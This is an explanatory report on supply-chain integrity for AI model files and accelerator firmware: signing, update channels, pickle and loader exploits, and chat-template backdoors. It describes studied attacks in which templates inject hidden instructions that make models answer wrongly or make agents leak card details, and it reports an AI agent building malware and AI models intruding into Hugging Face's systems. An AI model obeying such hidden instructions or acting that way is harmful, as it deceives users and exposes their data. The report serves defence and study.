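# Supply-chain integrity for model weights and NPU firmware: signing, pinning, verification and rollback

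## How models and accelerator firmware reach a machine

Supply-chain integrity for AI models means making sure that the files a computer loads to run a model are the ones their publisher made and the computer's owner intended to have. Some of these files make up the model, and others belong to the chip that does the arithmetic, most importantly the firmware it needs to work. The files arrive over the internet through several separate update channels, and many now arrive on an ordinary laptop without anyone requesting them.

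A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Four billion weights at one byte each take up about 4 GB. The smaller files that ship with them include a configuration that describes the model's layout, a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model reads, a chat template (a small program that turns a conversation into the model's exact input text) and sometimes code that loads everything else. The term "model file" covers all of these, since a change to any of them can change what the model does.

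A neural processing unit, or NPU, is a processor built to run neural networks efficiently. According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note*, Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines made for on-device AI, must have an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second. An NPU has its own control processor, which runs accelerator firmware, the chip vendor's program for managing the work sent to the chip. Graphics processors (GPUs), the other common accelerator, have firmware too. A runtime and a driver sit between the model and the firmware. The runtime turns the model into operations the chip supports, and the driver lets the operating system communicate with the chip. These layers must be compatible, and they often come from different companies.

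### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of a file containing only "hello" begins 2cf24dba. If the first byte is changed so that the file contains "Hello", the hash begins 185f8db3, and the remaining digits are just as different. A computer that has the original hash can compute the hash of the downloaded file and refuse the file if the two don't match. The same check detects a one-byte change in a 4 GB weights file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

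Checking a file against a hash is useful only if the expected hash comes from a trusted source. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed next to it. To prevent this, the publisher can sign the data with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed it and that it hasn't changed since. Because a model comes as many files, the publisher can list them with their hashes in a manifest and sign only the manifest. If an attacker changes a file, it no longer matches its hash in the manifest, and if they change that hash too, the signature check fails.

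The machine still needs the right public key before it can check a signature. An ordinary signature also does not expire on its own, so a flawed old version continues to pass the check after the publisher has released a fix.

### Downloads from a model hub

A model hub is a site that hosts model files for download. Hugging Face is the best known, and anyone with an account can publish there. Volunteers routinely take a company's released weights, quantize them (store each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on a personal computer) and upload the result under their own names. The name on the download page therefore often differs from the model maker's for innocent reasons, which makes an impostor harder to spot.

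A hub sends files only when a person or a program requests them, and programs make these requests automatically. Hugging Face's loading libraries fetch the current state of a repository unless the caller names a particular revision, so a server that restarts overnight can load different files from the ones its owner tested. The owner can refuse a change by naming a revision or keeping a local copy. This gives the owner more choice than an operating system or a browser does, but the owner must also do more of the checking, including whether a download contains code that will run as soon as the model loads.

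### Updates from the operating system

Microsoft ships models as part of Windows, in what it calls AI components. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* lists their contents as models, supporting runtimes and execution layers tuned to the hardware, so a single update can change both weights and executable code. One component, Phi Silica, is a small language model that apps can use for summarizing and rewriting. Others generate images or remove objects from photographs. Windows Update delivers the components on a separate schedule from the main Windows feature updates.

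Microsoft updates its AI components often. Its *Release history of AI components* has 34 entries on six dates between 27 March and 8 July 2025. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* reports that by August 2026 the list held 62 entries for Phi Silica alone and 60 for the image-processing component.

Part of that count comes from Microsoft building a separate package for each chip vendor's machines. In August 2026, Microsoft's *KB5124884* (2026) brought version 1.2608.951.0 of the image generator to PCs with AMD chips, and *KB5124883* (2026) brought the same version to PCs with Qualcomm chips. (A KB number identifies a Microsoft support article and the update it covers.) The versions do not always match. Of the three Phi Silica packages that Microsoft released on 26 June 2025, two were version 1.2506.707.0 and one was 1.2506.709.0. An auditor therefore cannot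 treat "Phi Silica" as one file with one hash, and owners of two different laptops may have nothing they can usefully compare.

Only Microsoft can publish through this channel, and updates don't require any action by the user. Microsoft's *KB5096568* (2026), a May 2026 Phi Silica update for Qualcomm machines, is typical. Windows Update downloads and installs it automatically on any eligible machine that has the latest cumulative Windows update, replacing the previous Phi Silica package. Microsoft says only that the update "includes improvements". After installation, the version number appears under Update history in Settings. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* found that the AI components get new versions every few weeks, with no visible difference and no detailed notes.

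Owners can view a machine's AI components more easily than they can refuse them. Notebookcheck counted nine on a Copilot+ PC and found that the owner could remove only one, the image generator, and only since 28 July 2026. The preview update that made it removable also updated four other components. Three of those four, which handle image search, content extraction and semantic analysis, appear in the 2025 release history under the KB numbers of general Windows updates. Someone who installs the month's security fixes therefore also gets the new models. Notebookcheck could not find a Microsoft page that explains whether a later AI update reinstalls a removed component.

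Microsoft has been giving users slightly more control over the AI models on their PCs. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* describes a settings page that lists each model's publisher, version and size and includes an uninstall button for Phi Silica. Microsoft already lets users remove Phi Silica from PCs that run it on a GPU, but the same document describes the model as "managed by the system" on NPU machines.

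### Updates from the browser

Google's Chrome browser has its own language model, Gemini Nano. Many people learned of it in spring 2026, when they found a 3 to 4 GB file named weights.bin in Chrome's data folder. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) explained that the file was the model. Chrome had downloaded it without a prompt or notification, and if a user deleted it, Chrome downloaded it again after the next restart. Google told the outlet that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and had begun rolling out an off switch in February 2026.

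Two accounts differ on what makes Chrome download Gemini Nano, though in both the download starts without the user deciding. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), it starts when a web page or other program first calls one of the browser's AI functions that depend on the model, such as the summarizer. A query about availability can also start it if scam detection is active in a new user profile. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* instead describes a download that started on every eligible device, whether or not anyone used the features, and a proposed code change that would make Chrome wait for signs of use. Both accounts may be right, because web pages and Chrome's own features both use the model.

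Chrome chooses which model to download based on the machine's hardware. It runs a small graphics program to estimate how fast the GPU is, then downloads a larger variant (around four billion parameters, or weights) or a smaller one (around two billion), or falls back to running on the main processor. After that, Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts. It checks daily for new LoRA weights, small add-on files that specialize the model for one task, such as proofreading. Chrome always downloads a new model in full, because computing the differences between two such large files can be slow. It keeps using the old model during the download, then switches to the new one without a pause. A new base model always needs new LoRA weights, so the two kinds of file must match.

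Only Google can publish Chrome's on-device model, and the browser has a way to enforce that. Chrome's component updater fetches parts of the browser separately from the main program, and *ai_on_device_model_component_observer* (2024), a source file from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, ties the on-device model to that updater. Chromium's *Component Updater* describes each component as a signed ZIP archive. The code that installs the component is already part of the browser and includes the SHA-256 hash of the public key for the component's signing key, so an archive signed with another key does not match. An attacker who controls the network or a download server would still have to steal the private key or change the browser itself.

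*Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reports that users can uninstall the model and keep it from returning with the "On-device AI" switch in Chrome's system settings, but that it comes back before long if they only delete its files by hand. Administrators can block the model across an organization by setting a policy. Tenable's *DTBC-0077*, a check drawn from the US Defense Information Systems Agency's security guide for Chrome, requires them to do so because Chrome downloads the model automatically if the policy is unset. Microsoft documents an equivalent policy for its Edge browser.

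Nobody can keep Chrome's built-in model on a version they trust. Ellis (2025), in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, a thread on a Google developer forum, asked whether one could install an older or newer model by hand. Thomas Steiner of Google's developer relations team replied that "there's no way to continue using an older model version" and that users would not know when an update had happened. Chrome deliberately withholds the version from web pages, so a site that depends on the model can detect a change only from the model's results. Users can still look up the version on an internal page, chrome://on-device-internals. Leung (2025), in *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?*, could not find it where the documentation placed it, because Google had moved it to that page. Another user found it listed there as 2025.06.30.1229.

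### Firmware in driver packages

Accelerator firmware usually comes in a package with the driver that loads it into the chip, and seldom has a separate updater. On Windows, this package includes a signed catalog, which is a manifest in the sense given above. The chip vendor writes the package, which can reach a laptop through Windows Update, the laptop maker's update tool or an installer from the vendor's website. On Linux, vendors contribute firmware files to a shared collection called linux-firmware, which each distribution repackages for its users. One machine can therefore receive different versions of the same vendor's firmware by different routes.

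A new driver release triggers the firmware update, and the machine's administrator can decline it. Few people know that they are deciding about firmware, because Windows shows the driver's version in Device Manager, but the version of the firmware inside the driver is rarely anywhere an ordinary user would look. Whether the chip checks the firmware's signature when it starts depends on the chip.

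Microsoft counts the chip vendors' runtimes, which it calls execution providers, among its AI components. Windows Update automatically installs Intel's runtime under Microsoft's *KB5096140* and AMD's under *KB5089175*. Notebookcheck found 63 entries for execution providers in the release list, more than for Phi Silica. An Intel laptop can therefore get its runtime from Windows Update and its NPU firmware from the laptop maker's tool a month later.

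Mismatches between a model and its driver can cause problems. To run Phi Silica on a GPU, Microsoft requires the latest driver directly from the GPU's manufacturer and warns that the default drivers from Windows Update or the PC maker may cause failures. The model comes through one company's channel but needs a driver from another company's channel to work reliably.

### What is new about these channels

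Antivirus definitions and graphics drivers have had their own update schedules for decades, and Chrome's component updater serves parts of the browser unrelated to AI. Much of the difference between these updates and those for models and accelerator firmware is one of degree.

Models take up far more space than ordinary programs. Windows Latest puts the monthly offline installers for Windows at 4 to 5 GB now that they include AI models, up from less than 800 MB before. Even a small language model can reach 1.3 GB, which web.dev's *Improve performance and UX for client-side AI* puts at more than 100 times the size of the median web page. Chrome's AI model takes up 4 GB, more than twice the roughly 1.5 GB that Kerns measured for the browser without it. Size matters for integrity because keeping a spare copy of the last good version takes up another 4 GB, while a spare copy of an ordinary program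 takes up almost no space. Chrome also deletes the model when disk space runs low, even in the middle of a session.

The number of publishers has grown as well. A single AMD laptop may hold models from Microsoft and Google, a runtime and firmware from AMD, and a quantized model that a stranger uploaded to a hub. Each publisher has its own signing key, or none, and its own versioning rules.

An analyst with enough patience can take a program apart and work out what an update changed. Comparing two versions of a weights file yields millions or billions of changed numbers, and there is no general method for determining from them how the model's behavior will differ. A malicious change therefore looks like a routine improvement. Testing the model's behavior helps, but a change designed to take effect only on a rare input can pass any test that doesn't include that input.

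Software makers have responded by trusting the source instead of the contents. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* allow developers to assume a model "is as safe as other Chrome code" if they can verify its provenance, as they can with the component updater. This rule is reasonable, and it is hard to see what else a browser maker could do, but it makes security depend almost entirely on the signature and the people who hold the key. Outside researchers provide a second check on ordinary software by taking updates apart, but that check is much weaker for weights.

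### The attackers, and the questions a check must answer

The first of the four attackers considered here is a false publisher, who has only an account and a plausible name and uploads a tampered model hoping someone will mistake it for the original. This attack works on model hubs but mostly fails against Windows Update and Chrome's component updater, because the machine checks for a signature from a signer fixed in advance.

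A compromised hub is more dangerous, since whoever controls it can replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it, or send a different file to a chosen victim. A stolen publisher account gives similar power over that publisher's models. Neither lets an attacker forge a signature if the publisher keeps the private key elsewhere. But if signing runs automatically for anyone logged in, an attacker with the stolen account can get a replacement file signed.

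A publisher can also be compromised by an intruder or employee who signs a malicious file with its key or alters the weights before signing. The file then passes every signature check, and automatic updates deliver it to every eligible machine. Defenses against this attacker have to come from outside the publisher, such as public records of what it signed or another party that can produce the same file from the same inputs.

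An attacker with local administrator rights, such as malware that has gained them or an employee at a data center, already has full control of the machine's software. The attacker can swap a file after it has passed the check, switch the check off, or install an old firmware version that has a valid signature and a known vulnerability. Only checks in hardware, below the operating system, can prevent this. But the administrator is usually the rightful owner, who may have good reasons to refuse an update or load their own model, and a check strong enough to stop the malware may also stop the owner.

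This list does not cover the danger of an honest publisher training a model badly and signing it. Such a model passes every integrity check because the file is genuine.

Against these attackers, a machine or its owner needs answers to five questions:

- Who made this? Chrome can answer for Gemini Nano because the key's fingerprint is in the browser. For a quantized model on a hub there are really two makers, the one who trained the weights and the one who converted them.
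- Is it unchanged? A check at download cannot catch a change that someone makes on the disk a week later, so the time of the check matters as much as the method.
- Is it the version I chose? On a hub the user can name one. With Gemini Nano, and with most of the Windows components, the publisher chooses.
- Can I go back? Chrome offers no way to return to an earlier model. For firmware the answer should sometimes be no, because an attacker can use an old version's flaws.
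- Is it what is running? The version numbers in Windows Settings and on Chrome's internal page come from software on the same machine, and an attacker with administrator rights can make that software display whatever they like.

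## How a model file can run code on the computer that loads it

Whether downloading a tampered model is equivalent to running a stranger's program depends on the file's format, the version and settings of the software that opens it, and what the owner connects the model to afterward. Security advice often treats the two as equivalent, and for some model files and loading software they are, but in other cases nothing in the file can make the computer execute code.

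The most serious thing a tampered file can do is run code on the host, meaning the computer's main processor and operating system. That code has the rights of whoever loaded the model, so it can usually read their files, steal saved passwords and open network connections. A compiled workload, which is a model already translated for one kind of chip, is the only kind of model file that also contains instructions for the accelerator. Ordinary weights files supply the numbers, and the runtime supplies the instructions that multiply them. A tampered file that runs no foreign code can still change how the model behaves, for example by making it give wrong answers or recommend a malicious website.

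Tampering that changes a model's behavior can still lead to harmful code running on the host. Many people now connect models to agents, programs that carry out the commands a model writes. If a tampered model writes a harmful command and the agent runs it on the host, the attack succeeds without exploiting any flaw in the loader.

### Pickle files

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, saves models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and Python has a simple interpreter that follows them. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes one instruction that imports a function by name and another that calls it with arguments from the file. A legitimate file uses these instructions to call functions that rebuild tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold the weights, but a malicious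 file can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands. The interpreter makes the call while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

The pickle format is designed to let a file run code when it is loaded, so no patch to Python can prevent this without breaking legitimate files. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) refers to many malicious repositories on Hugging Face that exploit pickle files. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models there that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine.

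Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded pickles in a "weights only" mode, which blocks any function outside a short list needed to rebuild weights. Users can turn the mode off, and some do because an older model won't load otherwise. Programs that call Python's pickle module directly don't get this protection.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to replace pickle for weights. A safetensors file has a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the pickle attack has no equivalent. The loader also refuses a file if the tensors listed in the header don't fill it exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). An attacker therefore can't append a program to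 the end.

GGUF, the single-file format for models that run on personal computers, has no function calls either, but it is less strict. Runtimes such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the byte ranges that the header points to, so anything after the last tensor has no effect on loading, and no runtime warns about it.

Neither format protects the rest of the download. A repository with safetensors weights can still contain a configuration file, Python code and a chat template. Someone can also train the weights themselves to misbehave. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates weights that appear harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantized to GGUF. The attack worked on three popular models and nine GGUF data types. Depending on the version of the attack, the quantized models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker chose or refused harmless requests. These attacks don't run foreign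 code on the host, and checking the file's format wouldn't detect them.

An attacker can also hide a program's bytes inside the weights by overwriting the least significant bits of each number, as researchers showed in 2021. The hidden program does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

A safetensors file may also have been converted from a pickle. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer found a way to hijack the Hugging Face service that does this conversion, according to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*. A converted file can't call functions, but an attacker may still have chosen the numbers in it.

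### Code from the repository

Some models have a design that the loading library doesn't include, so their makers publish Python code with the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library, mainly for text models, and its Diffusers library, for image, video and audio generation, both support this. In Transformers, the auto_map field in the configuration file specifies which Python files to use.

The libraries require the user's consent before running custom code from a model repository. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes the procedure. Loading first stops with an error that names the code file and suggests reading it. To continue, the user has to load the model again with `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then runs with the user's full rights, whatever format the weights are in. Many legitimate models need this setting, so it is easy to switch on without reading the code.

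In November 2026 the security company JFrog reported a repository built to run code by nearly every route at once, a case summarized in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On 24 November a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of real weights. The auto_map field pointed to the attacker's Python files. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was written to break out of the engine that runs it.

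Default settings would have stopped most of these attacks. PyTorch 2.6 or later blocks the pickles, and Transformers blocks the template attack by running templates in a sandbox, although some inference servers run templates without one. Neither defense protects a user who has set trust_remote_code=True, because the model's Python files then run before the library reads any weights.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent, ARTEX running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. It doesn't know who was directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the program on its own machine, and the program sent that machine's API key and database password to Hugging Face. JFrog learned so much about the agent because of this leak. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because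 it contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

A much cruder attack reached far more people in May 2026, when a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model passed 200,000 downloads and appeared among Hugging Face's top trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) found that the repository's loader script fetched and ran a program that steals passwords on Windows. The attacker had copied the real model's description almost word for word. Safeguards in loading libraries don't apply here, because the victim runs the script by hand.

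### Bugs in the loader

The consent setting protects a user only if the library checks it before running anything. In 2026 researchers published several ways around it.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the worst of these flaws. An attacker could name a second repository in a field of the configuration file, and Transformers would download Python code from there and run it. This happened during an ordinary load, even if the user had set trust_remote_code=False. Pluto found the flaw in versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, on machines that also have the "kernels" package, which fetches ready-made accelerator routines from the hub. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected in its database entry *CVE-2026-4372* (2026). Pluto's narrower range is probably right, since Pluto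 identified the release that introduced the vulnerable code, but the remedy in either case is upgrading to 5.3.0 or later.

Hugging Face released the fixed version on 4 March 2026. The database entry followed on 24 May, and trade press coverage, such as *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), appeared in June. Anyone who upgraded only after reading such coverage would have stayed exposed for three months after the fix was available, on top of the six months before it.

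In July, Zaban and Shani published flaws in Diffusers, a library downloaded about seven million times a month. The library fetched a repository's configuration in one request and used it to determine whether to ask for consent. It then fetched the remaining files in a second request and determined again, from the downloaded files, which code to load. Custom code that appeared only at the second step ran without consent.

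Attackers could arrange this in several ways. A Python file with one particular name ran even though the first step did not recognize it as custom code. An attacker could also change the repository between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in the researchers' tests. The attacker could not target a chosen victim this way, but could eventually catch some downloaders of a popular repository by switching it back and forth. When the model came from a folder on the user's own disk, the library skipped the check. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10 for the flaws. Version 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released about three months before the publication, performs the check when it loads the code.

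Zaban and Shani reported a related flaw in Transformers. After a user has read a repository's code and consented to it, the library might fetch a newer version and run that instead. It prints a warning when this happens but doesn't wait for the user to respond.

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (note VU#456290) on 1 September 2026. In versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1, the library copies a repository's custom text-generation code to the local disk before it asks for consent. If the user declines, the code does not run, but the file stays. CERT/CC warns that where several programs share a cache, a later load that the user does trust might pick up the attacker's file. The flaw therefore lets an attacker put a file on the disk, but the code in it runs only if there is a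 second mistake. No patch existed when the note came out, and upgrading to version 5.3.0 to fix the flaw that Pluto found would not have fixed this one.

Loaders can also have memory-safety bugs. These are flaws in the program that reads the file, so they can exist even if the repository contains no Python code and the file format doesn't allow function calls. A GGUF header gives the length of each piece of text and the number of items in each list. If a loader written in C or C++ accepts a false length, it may write outside the memory it set aside, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use that to run code. A milder example comes from Lionhearrtt in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Illegal or restricted content*, which reported a 44-byte file as suspicious. The file turned out to be a researcher's demonstration that llama.cpp's Python reader lacked length limits that its C++ reader enforces.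 The file's tags describe a denial of service, such as a crash, rather than code execution.

Model hubs also open untrusted files. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had modified any public model. Still, the episode makes an attack through a compromised hub more realistic than it might have seemed a year earlier.

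### Chat templates

A chat template runs every time the model answers. It is usually written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. GGUF files contain the template, while repositories with safetensors or PyTorch weights keep it in a separate file.

A template can run code directly on the host if the program that processes it gives it access to Python. JFrog knows of only one public case of this happening when a GGUF file is loaded, CVE-2024-34359, which affects only versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Current runtimes restrict what the template can do, and those written in C++ have no Python for it to access.

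A confined template can still add text to the model's input, because that is its function. An attacker can write a template that inserts an instruction the model treats as coming from whoever set up the system. The user never sees this instruction in the chat window. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the method in July 2025 and warned that a repository's page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. *BadTemplate* (2026) also uses a template to hide an instruction in the system prompt, without training the model.

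Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well this works. They changed only the templates of 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each altered template added a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a particular phrase. In one test, the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

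Each model answered 500 factual questions with the clean template and with the altered one, each with and without the phrase. With the clean template and no phrase, the models were right 90% of the time on average. The phrase alone or the altered template alone made almost no difference, but with both, accuracy fell to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer is a priest.

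A second test used an instruction to include an attacker's web address. The models never included the address without the trigger, but when it was present they printed the address openly in about 90% of answers, hid it in an HTML comment in 81% and wrote it in encoded form in 67%. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Similar rates would be expected, since each engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

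The results most directly relevant to code execution come from Fogel and colleagues' tests of three models on two agent benchmarks, in 3,868 runs. On the first benchmark, AgentDojo, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. Qwen's lower figure is not very reassuring. The model usually failed to act on the hidden instruction because it kept working on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, and it didn't refuse the instruction.

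Defenses against prompt injection (hostile instructions in web pages or emails that an agent reads) mostly had no effect, because they guard text from outside and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. One defense cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

The researchers also gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task, with a template that reacted to a checkout form. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. Four trials is a small number, and the researchers chose a trigger that suited the task, but a real attacker could do so just as easily. Fogel and colleagues also observed that models that follow instructions better are more vulnerable. If they are right, better models will not solve the problem,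 but they did not establish that following instructions better causes the vulnerability.

### The Malspark scan

In November 2026 the method appeared in real attacks. Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

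An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 22 November the account created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models people expected companies to release. It uploaded its two working models, advertised as "uncensored", on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program after the last tensor, where runtimes don't read. The chat templates were clean at first, but the account replaced both on 26 November.

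The new template made the model begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program is a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the machine. It steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

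Loading either model or chatting with it does nothing to the host, because the attack needs a person to run the command. This makes it weaker than a malicious pickle, but people who run models at home often paste commands from a chat window into a terminal. Because of the delay, a reviewer who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, and only a machine pinned to that version would have avoided the later change. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November has the trojan on disk without the template that would prompt them to start it.

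The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Nobody knows what the script did, because Düzgün could not retrieve it.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, of which Mir2k's two accounted for 1,946. Düzgün writes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the article's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims. The number of infected machines is unknown and may be far smaller, given what each attack required the user to do.

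Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). That day KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, which has its own download site. The copy's SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file. Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies from other hubs or from people's disks.

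Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories out of 226,310, a low rate of about one in 45,000. The method can detect only suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so the figure does not count models trained to misbehave. The scan also took place two days after Hugging Face had removed the repositories that JFrog reported.

### What file scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploads with several tools, and companies often run their own. Pradhan and colleagues tested five openly available tools on pickle files in 2026. They used 85 malicious models from an earlier collection, 3,000 new malicious models of their own and 3,000 harmless models from Hugging Face.

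| Tool | Known malicious models caught (of 85) | New malicious models caught (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 63 | 2,681 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 85 | 2,039 | 54 |
| Fickling | 85 | 3,000 | 2,834 |

PickleScan and ModelScan look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. They detected nearly all the old attacks but none of the new ones, which use functions that aren't on the list. Fickling flags any function that isn't on its list of safe ones. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so a warning from it would be almost no evidence that a model is malicious. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors the system calls made as it loads. It did well on the new attacks and raised no false alarms, but it missed a quarter of the old attacks, and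 it has to run in isolation because it executes the file.

PyTorch's loader has the best balance for most users, and it also refuses to load a suspicious file, whereas a scanner only reports it. All 961 of its misses came from one type of attack, which relies on an altered copy of a standard Python module. An attacker needs to get that copy onto the victim's machine along with the model, so a pickle file alone would not be enough.

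These rates do not predict how a scanner will perform on future malicious uploads. Pradhan and colleagues designed the new models to evade scanners, which ordinary criminals may not try to do. But the lists will always be incomplete. *The Art of Hide and Seek* makes the same argument about Hugging Face's scanner, which combines lists of allowed and forbidden functions. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples to Hugging Face, four of its five scanners flagged none of them, and the fifth marked two of the three attack types as suspicious.

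Scanners for pickle files are even less useful against a malicious GGUF file. Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with altered templates to Hugging Face, and its scan finished without a warning. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about the Malspark models either. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which leaves out many quantized models. Compression hid the trojan in one of the Mir2k files from any scanner that looks for the usual marks of a Windows program.

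Templates should be easier to check than weights, because they are short programs in readable text. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, so a hub could plausibly have people review every one. The researchers suggest comparing a downloaded template with the one the model's maker published, and they released a tool that does so. But the comparison also flags changes that many organizations make for good reasons. A scanner could instead look for the typical structure of a hidden trigger. This would have caught the researchers' own examples, but an attacker who expects such a scanner can disguise the structure. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

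Düzgün has published a tool, gguf-radar, that examines the template and the bytes after the last tensor, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool and, because the project was only two days old, advises reading its code first and running it in isolation. Users of llama.cpp can also supply a template they have reviewed in place of the embedded one, which ThreatRoundup recommends to teams. This avoids any hidden instruction in the original template, including one that a scanner would miss, but it doesn't protect against weights trained to misbehave.

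## How an accelerator loads its firmware and runs a compiled model

A compiled workload contains instructions for the accelerator, so loading one means running someone's program on the chip. The chip's firmware is already running by then and controls what the workload can access. Public documents describe how AMD's laptop NPU and Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, a server card, load firmware and run workloads. Intel has published less about its NPU, but the source code of its Linux driver shows part of the process.

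All three chips get their firmware from a file on the host's disk, and the driver has to supply it again after every restart. Replacing that file therefore changes what the driver gives the chip after the next restart.

### AMD's NPU

According to Santan's *AMD NPU* (2024), AMD's Linux driver uses the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a separate processor for security tasks, to load the NPU's signed firmware and start the microcontroller that runs it. The driver then waits for a signal that the firmware is running. The NPU loses power when the computer sleeps, so the driver repeats this procedure when the computer wakes. If an attacker altered only the running copy of the firmware, the next sleep would therefore probably erase the change.

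Santan doesn't explain the signature check, including whose key the PSP trusts and whether it would refuse an old version with a known flaw. Zhang and Laccabue's *[PATCH V1 3/6] accel/amdxdna*, a driver change proposed in March 2026, moves the code that communicates with the PSP into a file that AMD's next NPU generation, AIE4, can share. In that code, the driver gives the PSP the firmware, has the PSP start it, and later has the PSP release the memory region. If the PSP also checks the signature, as Santan's description implies, malware with administrator rights can't disable the check just by changing the driver.

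The driver does make one check of its own. Code in another change from the same series, *[PATCH V1 1/6] accel/amdxdna* (Hou, 2026), compares the version of the firmware's communication protocol with a table and refuses any version outside it. This catches mismatched drivers and firmware but does little against an attacker, because an old firmware release with a security flaw may use the same protocol version as the release that fixed it.

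Once the firmware is running, the NPU can accept a model. AMD's compiler turns the model into two binaries. The first, the overlay, contains the programs for the grid of small processors that do the arithmetic and the settings for the connections between them. The second, ctrlcode, is a sequence of commands that the microcontroller runs to direct the overlay, including commands that control when data is copied from the computer's main memory.

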